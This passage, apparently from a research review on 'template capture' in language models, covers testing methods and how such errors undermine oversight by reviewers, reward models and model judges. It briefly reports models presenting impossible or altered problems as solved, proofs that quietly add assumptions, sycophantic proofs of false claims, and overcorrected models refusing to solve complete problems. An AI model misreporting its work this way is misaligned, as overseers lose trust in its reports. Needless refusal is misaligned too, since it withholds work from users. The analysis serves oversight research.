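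The 2026 version of the study adds reasoning models, which did much better than ordinary models. But the accuracy of most still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, although they scored 97% and 90% on the much harder MATH-500 competition problems. o1-preview's accuracy varied far less, though Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had seen similar problems in training.

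Newer models seem steadier, at least on textbook calculations. Ran and colleagues made 1,730 versions of their atmospheric science problems with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording. None of the models they tested did significantly worse on either kind. The best, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, solved 97.6% of the unmodified problems. But Ran and colleagues also report that even the strongest models often used the usual method when a condition in the problem made it invalid. If so, a model can be stable under harmless changes and still be open to template capture, which is another reason to measure stability and template capture separately.

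### Failure through length

Long problems create more opportunities for mistakes. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole solution without an error only about 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Besides their puzzles, Malek and colleagues generated simple tasks of any length they chose. In one, a model had to pick which of four true/false assignments made a logical formula true. With formulas up to four levels deep and 16 propositions to draw on, o1 was always right. With up to eight levels it was right 73% of the time, and with up to twelve only 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The rules of logic were the same throughout, and no famous problem was involved.

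An altered problem should need no more steps than the original, and the reworded control should be about as long as the altered problem. The boat puzzle meets the first condition, since checking that 290 kg is less than 300 kg takes far less work than planning nine crossings. In many competition mathematics and programming tests, the altered problem needs a longer or harder method, so a drop in accuracy could come from the extra work. Researchers should also report responses cut off by a length limit separately, since an unfinished trace doesn't show which answer the model would have given.

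### Repeated runs

Testing each version only once can make an unreliable model look captured. Suppose a model solves every original but solves the altered problem and the control only half the time, and gives the old answer whenever it fails the altered problem. In a single run, it solves the control in half of the sets, and in half of those it gives the old answer to the altered problem. The capture rate is 50%, although the model does no better on the control than on the altered problem.

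Running each version ten times would mostly prevent this. If a set counts only when the model solves the control at least nine times, a set whose control the model solves half the time has only about a 1% chance of qualifying by luck. The researcher can then average how often the model gives the old answer across the qualifying sets.

Taking only the most common of ten answers would be a mistake, because the full distribution is more informative. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the most common answer to the difficult variations was wrong, so voting would have discarded the occasional correct answer.

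Each attempt also needs a new conversation, because one altered problem can lead the model to look for changes in the next. When Yan and colleagues put five other altered problems and their solutions in the prompt, the scores of nine leading models rose by an average of 10 points, and o1's rose from 30 to 44. A test that presents all its items in one conversation would partly measure how quickly the model adapts to altered problems.

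Researchers should choose the edits before running the models they want to compare, or at least choose them using different models. Keeping only the edits that a model failed on would inflate its capture rate.

### Ambiguous questions

Some altered puzzles have more than one defensible answer. To address this, Jang and colleagues added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". This rules out an answer with five crossings when one would do, but it also hints that the solution is simple. The same instruction should therefore appear in all four versions.

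Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised a puzzle whenever a model gave a logically valid answer they hadn't intended. This is sensible, but it finds only the ambiguities that show up in those models' answers. Asking people to solve every version beforehand would find more, and would also test whether people find the "obvious" answers obvious. Some of these people should learn the original puzzle first, so that they have a familiar solution to resist.

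### Checks on model judges

A simple program can mark an answer such as "9". Explanations and strategies need a person or a model to judge them, and models are better at judging answers than at judging reasoning. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study, the model judge agreed with people about 96% of the time on whether an answer was correct, far more often than on how to classify individual steps. Fascendini and colleagues compared their judge with a person on 240 responses. For accuracy, kappa was 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

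Other judges have done much worse. Malek and colleagues tested four models as judges of the trivial puzzles, asking whether the known solution supported the model's conclusion and whether the reasoning was different. GPT-4o made errors on 65% to 80% of one group of answers, depending on which model had written them. It was almost certainly rejecting correct answers, although the paper describes the errors as wrong answers that the judge accepted. The percentages fit the numbers of correct answers, and the paper calls the resulting scores conservative. If a judge rejected controls at that rate, most sets would drop out of the capture rate.

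Judges are also less critical of reasoning that ends in the right answer. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested models on flawed reasoning by students. The models detected the flaws 93.5% of the time when the final answer was wrong, but 83% of the time when it was right. This would make a judge more likely to miss cases like o1's answer to the chameleon puzzle, where an incomplete argument borrowed from the original led to a correct yes. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions on each of the four versions, because a judge that does well on originals may still misjudge answers to the altered problems.

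### Public items wear out

Once a puzzle is public, later models may train on it. A month after the Alice problem came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved the original almost every time and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version that included both Alice and Bob, although the logic was very similar.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. To test whether such a leak could produce the same pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the Alice problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most variations of the original. It also solved the version with Bob alone, but still failed on the version with both Alice and Bob. The experiment shows that training on a puzzle can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude, since one month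 left very little time for that to happen.

Training on altered puzzles can also make them new templates. A model that has learned to answer "one" for the 300 kg boat might give the same answer when the limit is 130 kg. The car wash question is already famous enough for this to happen.

A test needs a private set of items that the researchers replace from time to time. They can publish the rules for making the edits without publishing the items. Keeping some old public items is still useful, because a model that does well on them but badly on new ones has probably learned the items rather than the skill.

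### The opposite error

A model that has learned to treat puzzles as altered may mishandle genuine ones. For example, it might treat the 105 kg boat problem as trivial because of the new number and answer "one". Either the original or the harmless edit can reveal this overcorrection, but a test of only altered problems would reward it.

The clearest evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small Qwen model to misread "at most n" as "less than n", then tried to correct the misreading with further training on problems the model wrote itself. The most successful method used answers from a copy of the model that did not have the misreading.

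Suppose the list is 3, 5, 7, 10, and the question is how many numbers are at most 7. The correct answer is three, but misreading "at most" as "less than" gives two. If the limit is 8, both readings give three, because 8 isn't in the list. After three rounds of training, the model was right on 23% to 58% of the questions where the misreading gave a wrong answer, up from 5% or less. But when the limit wasn't in the list, the model increasingly counted the next number above it too, which gives four when the limit is 8. It counted too many in 18% to 38% of its answers to such questions.

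Only four of the 10,924 problems that the misreading models wrote had both a limit missing from the list and a number just above that limit that the model could wrongly count. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test whether adding more such problems would have prevented the new error. But they would have missed this error if they had tested only questions where the misreading leads to a wrong answer.

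Training on incomplete problems can have a more extreme effect. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, removed either a necessary fact or the question from math problems, so that the right response was to ask for more information. A model trained only on these incomplete problems also asked for more information on every complete problem, and solved none. A model trained on both kinds of problem didn't do this.

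Instructions can cause milder overcorrection. When told it could ask for missing information, Claude 3.7 did so on 50% of problems with missing facts in one of the two test sets, up from 23%. It also asked on 8% of complete problems, up from 2%. The instruction to take problems literally did far more harm, cutting Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on original school problems by nearly half. Models can also overcorrect without any special prompt, as when Claude Opus 4.6 applied hidden requirements to everyday questions in which they no longer held.

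Training can avoid overcorrection. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems. The model earned a reward for solving a problem or correctly calling it unsolvable, and lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Its detection of unsolvable problems rose from 39% to 88%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43% to 69%. When the researchers kept the penalty but removed the unsolvable problems from the training data, the model stopped calling any problem unsolvable.

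*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises didn't harm performance on hard mathematics, and slightly improved it at several levels of difficulty. But recognising a missing premise is different from choosing between two methods for a complete problem. Nobody seems to have trained a model on altered versions of famous puzzles and then measured whether it got worse at the originals and at versions with harmless edits.

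## What template capture means for oversight

Researchers who test for template capture know the right answer in advance. In practice, a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, usually has to decide whether to trust a model's answer using only the problem, the answer and the reasoning trace.

Template capture makes oversight harder in three ways. A model's reasoning trace may contain good reasoning about a different problem. A right answer may come with reasoning that didn't produce it. And a reviewing model trained on similar text may have learned the same familiar solution and therefore approve the mistake.

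Template capture can produce a misleading trace without any deception. A model that gives seven crossings for the farmer and the goat is wrong, but nothing about the error suggests an aim to mislead. Reviewers will miss such errors if they look only for signs of concealment, and will misjudge the model if they treat every misleading trace as a lie. Some cases are harder to classify. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models sometimes notice that a problem is impossible and still present it as solved. This misleads the user, but it could come from either an aim to deceive or a habit of always delivering a solution.

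### Good reasoning about the wrong problem

A reviewer who only checks whether each step follows from the last can approve a trace in which the model changed the problem at the start. The model that misread the altered ant puzzle produced such a trace.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in research mathematics. The team built a system in which models write and check proofs of open problems. During development, they saw models add an assumption or prove only a special case, then present the result as the theorem they had been asked to prove. This probably isn't template capture, since an open problem has no known solution to fall back on, and the models may simply have swapped a hard problem for an easier one. But the reviewer faces the same difficulty, because the proof can be valid and checking its logic won't reveal the change.

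Reward models are automatic reviewers that score another model's solutions, either for training or to pick the best of several. Some do this almost as well without seeing the problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested small reward models on mathematics problems. In one experiment, letting a reward model pick from 16 solutions raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the researchers deleted the question and showed the reward model only the solutions, accuracy still rose to 66.1%.

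A scorer like this might give a high mark to a well-written solution of the original puzzle. But most of the 16 solutions were presumably attempts at the right question, so including the question could add little. The scores also changed a lot when the researchers put random numbers into the question, so the reward models did compare its numbers with those in the solution. They might detect a mismatch between a 300 kg boat in the problem and a 100 kg boat in the solution. The experiment doesn't show whether they would detect a single changed word, such as "drifting" for "sailing".

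### Removing one step at a time

A right answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. o1's answer to the altered chameleon puzzle was correct, but its argument was incomplete. *PRIME* (2026), a test for programs that check solutions, includes a case in which a model calculates a circle's area with the formula for circumference. If the radius is 2, both formulas give $4\pi$, and a reviewer who checks only the result will approve a method that fails for every other radius.

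The model may also have reached its answer without relying on the steps it wrote. In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried to measure how often this happens. They call reasoning decorative if the answer doesn't depend on it and the model does about as well without it. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, which were judging whether a review is positive, school mathematics, sorting news by topic, medical exam questions, common sense and science. The test works as follows:

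1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program splits the reasoning into sentences.
2. The program deletes one sentence, gives the model the question with the remaining sentences, and records the new answer. It repeats this for every sentence.
3. The program also gives the model the question with only one of the sentences, again for every sentence.

Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer. Sufficiency is the share of single sentences that are enough to get the original answer back. The combined score is

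$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}),$$

which is close to 1 if the model needs every sentence and no sentence is enough alone. The table shows the two measures for six of the models.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
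| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok 4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Claude answered 93% of 486 medical questions correctly, but deleting a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, which their answers barely depend on, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models such as o4-mini and R1 depend on their reasoning steps.

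One objection is that a model can use a step it doesn't need. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 as 60 + 42 and then checks it as 120 − 18. Both calculations give 102, so deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if both contributed to it.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with $k$ independent routes to the answer should have a necessity of at most $1/k$. They argue that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for deciding whether a review is positive. But the objection stands, because their bound implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to explain the low necessity. If either route supports the answer alone, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, and the necessity is zero.

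The test also leaves the question in the prompt, so the model can solve it again. A model can tell that "very, very slow" is a complaint without written steps. For three models that the researchers had classed as decorative, necessity was between 3% and 18% on reviews with a single signal. It rose to between 28% and 35% on reviews they wrote with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Low necessity may therefore be due to an easy question as much as to unused reasoning.

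The high figures may reflect a scoring error. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. When o4-mini had the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Losing information can't explain a result so far below chance. More likely, the program couldn't read many of o4-mini's replies and counted them as changed answers. The researchers found one error of this kind in their program, and correcting it lowered Claude's necessity on news topics from 73% to 3.5%.

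The remaining, narrower finding is that several models seldom need any particular sentence of their reasoning when they can reread the question. That is a good reason not to treat a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. The finding provides little evidence about template capture, since none of the six tasks used altered problems. High necessity wouldn't rule out capture either, because a model might need every line of the seven-crossing solution to arrive at seven even though that solution is for the wrong puzzle.

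Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, raise the opposite objection to deletion. Deleting a step also removes information, so a changed answer may only show that the model has lost a fact it needed. They keep every step and scramble the order instead. If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens after trace $s$, and $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$ are scrambled copies of the trace, their score is

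$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)}).$$

A large $F$ means that scrambling the steps makes the answer much less likely. The choice of test mattered in training a small Gemma model, which solved 37% of a set of unfamiliar logic problems and games before training. Rewarding correct answers alone raised this to 42%, and adding a reward for a high $F$ raised it to 47%. Replacing the $F$ reward with one based on deleting steps lowered it to 34%. But scrambling can also miss steps that the model relies on, because the order of some steps doesn't matter. For example, a model that adds up the weights of four passengers gets the same total in any order.

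### Reviewers that share the mistake

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error. Some may also arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others.

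Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the usual formula, $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches their estimate. A hundred such judges would be worth only 4.6. Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models as markers and finds that their errors are correlated too, though disagreement among the human raters could explain part of this.

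*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that similarity between solver and checker itself matters. The study tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family. Training for reasoning made models less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking other families' work.

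These results fit the idea of a shared template, but they could also occur because similar models find the same problems hard. A reviewer that can't solve a problem might accept a wrong answer even if no familiar solution influenced its judgment.

Using the same model to write and review doesn't always ruin the review. In one set of runs, An and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to write proofs and to check them. The checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and mathematicians upheld all 17. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 15% of the checker's approvals were wrong on average, all 17 would still be right about 6% of the time. The problems were also open, so there was no well-known solution that both the writer and the checker might have relied on.

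A reviewer's own knowledge can override the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to mark answers to factual questions strictly against a supplied key, then replaced the correct answers in the key with false ones. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The effect nearly vanished when the false answer matched the judge's own belief, so the judges could follow the instructions when the key didn't conflict with their beliefs. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor more detailed instructions solved the problem.

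This is close to a judge with a template of its own, but the judges mostly made the less dangerous error of rejecting answers they should have marked correct. They did especially badly on answers that matched the false key. GPT-4o scored about 50%, which is what a judge would score by rejecting every answer. On an altered puzzle, a judge with the same tendency would reject the new answer, causing a false alarm, more often than it would approve the old one.

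Model judges can do well on altered problems when they are given the originals. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned 504 competition problems into requests to prove false statements. GPT-5 offered a proof for 29% of them. Among the problems that originally required a proof, the rate was 21.5% when GPT-5 could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. A panel of three calls to a smaller GPT-5 model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time. But the panel was given the original problem alongside the altered one, which a reviewer in ordinary use wouldn't have. The paper also treats the errors as sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with a user's false claim, so they may not involve a familiar solution.

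The judges in the studies of altered puzzles also had the correct answers. Nobody seems to have tested the case that matters most for oversight, in which a reviewing model gets only the altered problem and a trace that ends in the old answer. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly models' errors correlate on altered problems either. The correlation could well be higher than on ordinary questions, because models that give a famous puzzle's original answer all make the same error.

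### What a trace can reveal

Reading the trace still catches errors that the answer alone would hide, such as the contradiction in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plan for the 300 kg boat. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a similar case in an agent whose stored memory of earlier tasks linked problems that mention Tuesday with doubling a total. A new problem mentioned Tuesday but ruled out doubling, so the answer was 61. The agent worked out that 61 was correct, then doubled it and answered 122. Its working shows where it dropped the condition, which a reader could not tell from the answer alone.

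This can happen even without a familiar problem. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about invented things with names such as "Kitylu", then new facts that supported or undermined a conclusion. Nearly all the models handled supporting facts better than undermining ones. Several correctly wrote that a new fact weakened the conclusion, but they kept their original answer. A reviewer who compares what the model wrote about the fact with its answer can see the contradiction.

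A trace can also contain information that the prompt doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro could supply the number 11 from a Putnam mathematics competition problem when the prompt omitted it. A number that is neither stated in the prompt nor derived from it is a good clue that the model is working from memory.

A visible contradiction in a trace is strong evidence of an error, but a trace without one is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because it can leave out something that decided the answer. The chess players' reports similarly left out where they had failed to look. Yu and colleagues added hints to problems and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Even after training with their reward, the small Gemma model acknowledged the hint in only 34% of these cases, compared with 20% for the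 next best method. Larger models may do better.

### Practices for reviewers

Reviewers can write down the problem's conditions before they see the solution. For the goat puzzle, the list would be one farmer, one goat and a boat that holds both. Any steps in the trace that account for a wolf will then stand out. Seeing a plausible answer first could harm a review, much as an early misleading finding harmed the medical students' diagnoses.

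The evidence for this practice is indirect. Writing down the task first helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash question, but the model was solving the problem, not reviewing an answer. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) suggests the practice might work because a condition the model has stated will influence everything it writes afterwards. But the paper assumes this rather than showing it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated the 300 kg limit and then ignored it. After restating the conditions, the reviewer still has to compare the answer with them.

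The next practice is to check the result against the problem as written, separately from checking the logic. An and colleagues have a model compare the problem, word by word, with the statement the proof actually proves. They automatically reject the proof if there is any difference, such as an added assumption. The checker sees the finished proof but not the reasoning that led to it, because they found that a model checking its own proof in the same session tended to accept its arguments. They didn't test the system without the word-by-word comparison, so nobody knows how many errors it caught.

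For many puzzles, a short program can do this check. In a river-crossing puzzle, it can add up the weights in each boat and confirm that everyone gets across. If the question asks for the fewest crossings, the program must check that too. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions that depend on recalling facts. To check a medical diagnosis, the reviewer may need the same knowledge as the model that made it.

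An organisation can estimate how often its reviewers miss template capture by slipping altered problems with known answers into their work. Some should come with a fluent solution that gives the original problem's answer, and others with a correct solution, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score. If a reviewer approves 10 of 50 wrong solutions, the miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for much the same purpose, to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. These tests measure the problem but don't fix it, and they will stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them.

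Human reviewers need the same tests. Someone who has approved a hundred correct solutions by the same method has seen it work far more often than Luchins's participants saw theirs work, and a reviewer who knows the original puzzle may make the same mistake as the model and accept the old answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that people also favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, although the research they cite is about people rating themselves too highly. Nobody seems to have measured how often human reviewers approve old answers to altered problems. Time pressure made Luchins's participants much more rigid, so a reviewer with a long queue and a deadline is probably more likely to miss these errors than one with time for each case.
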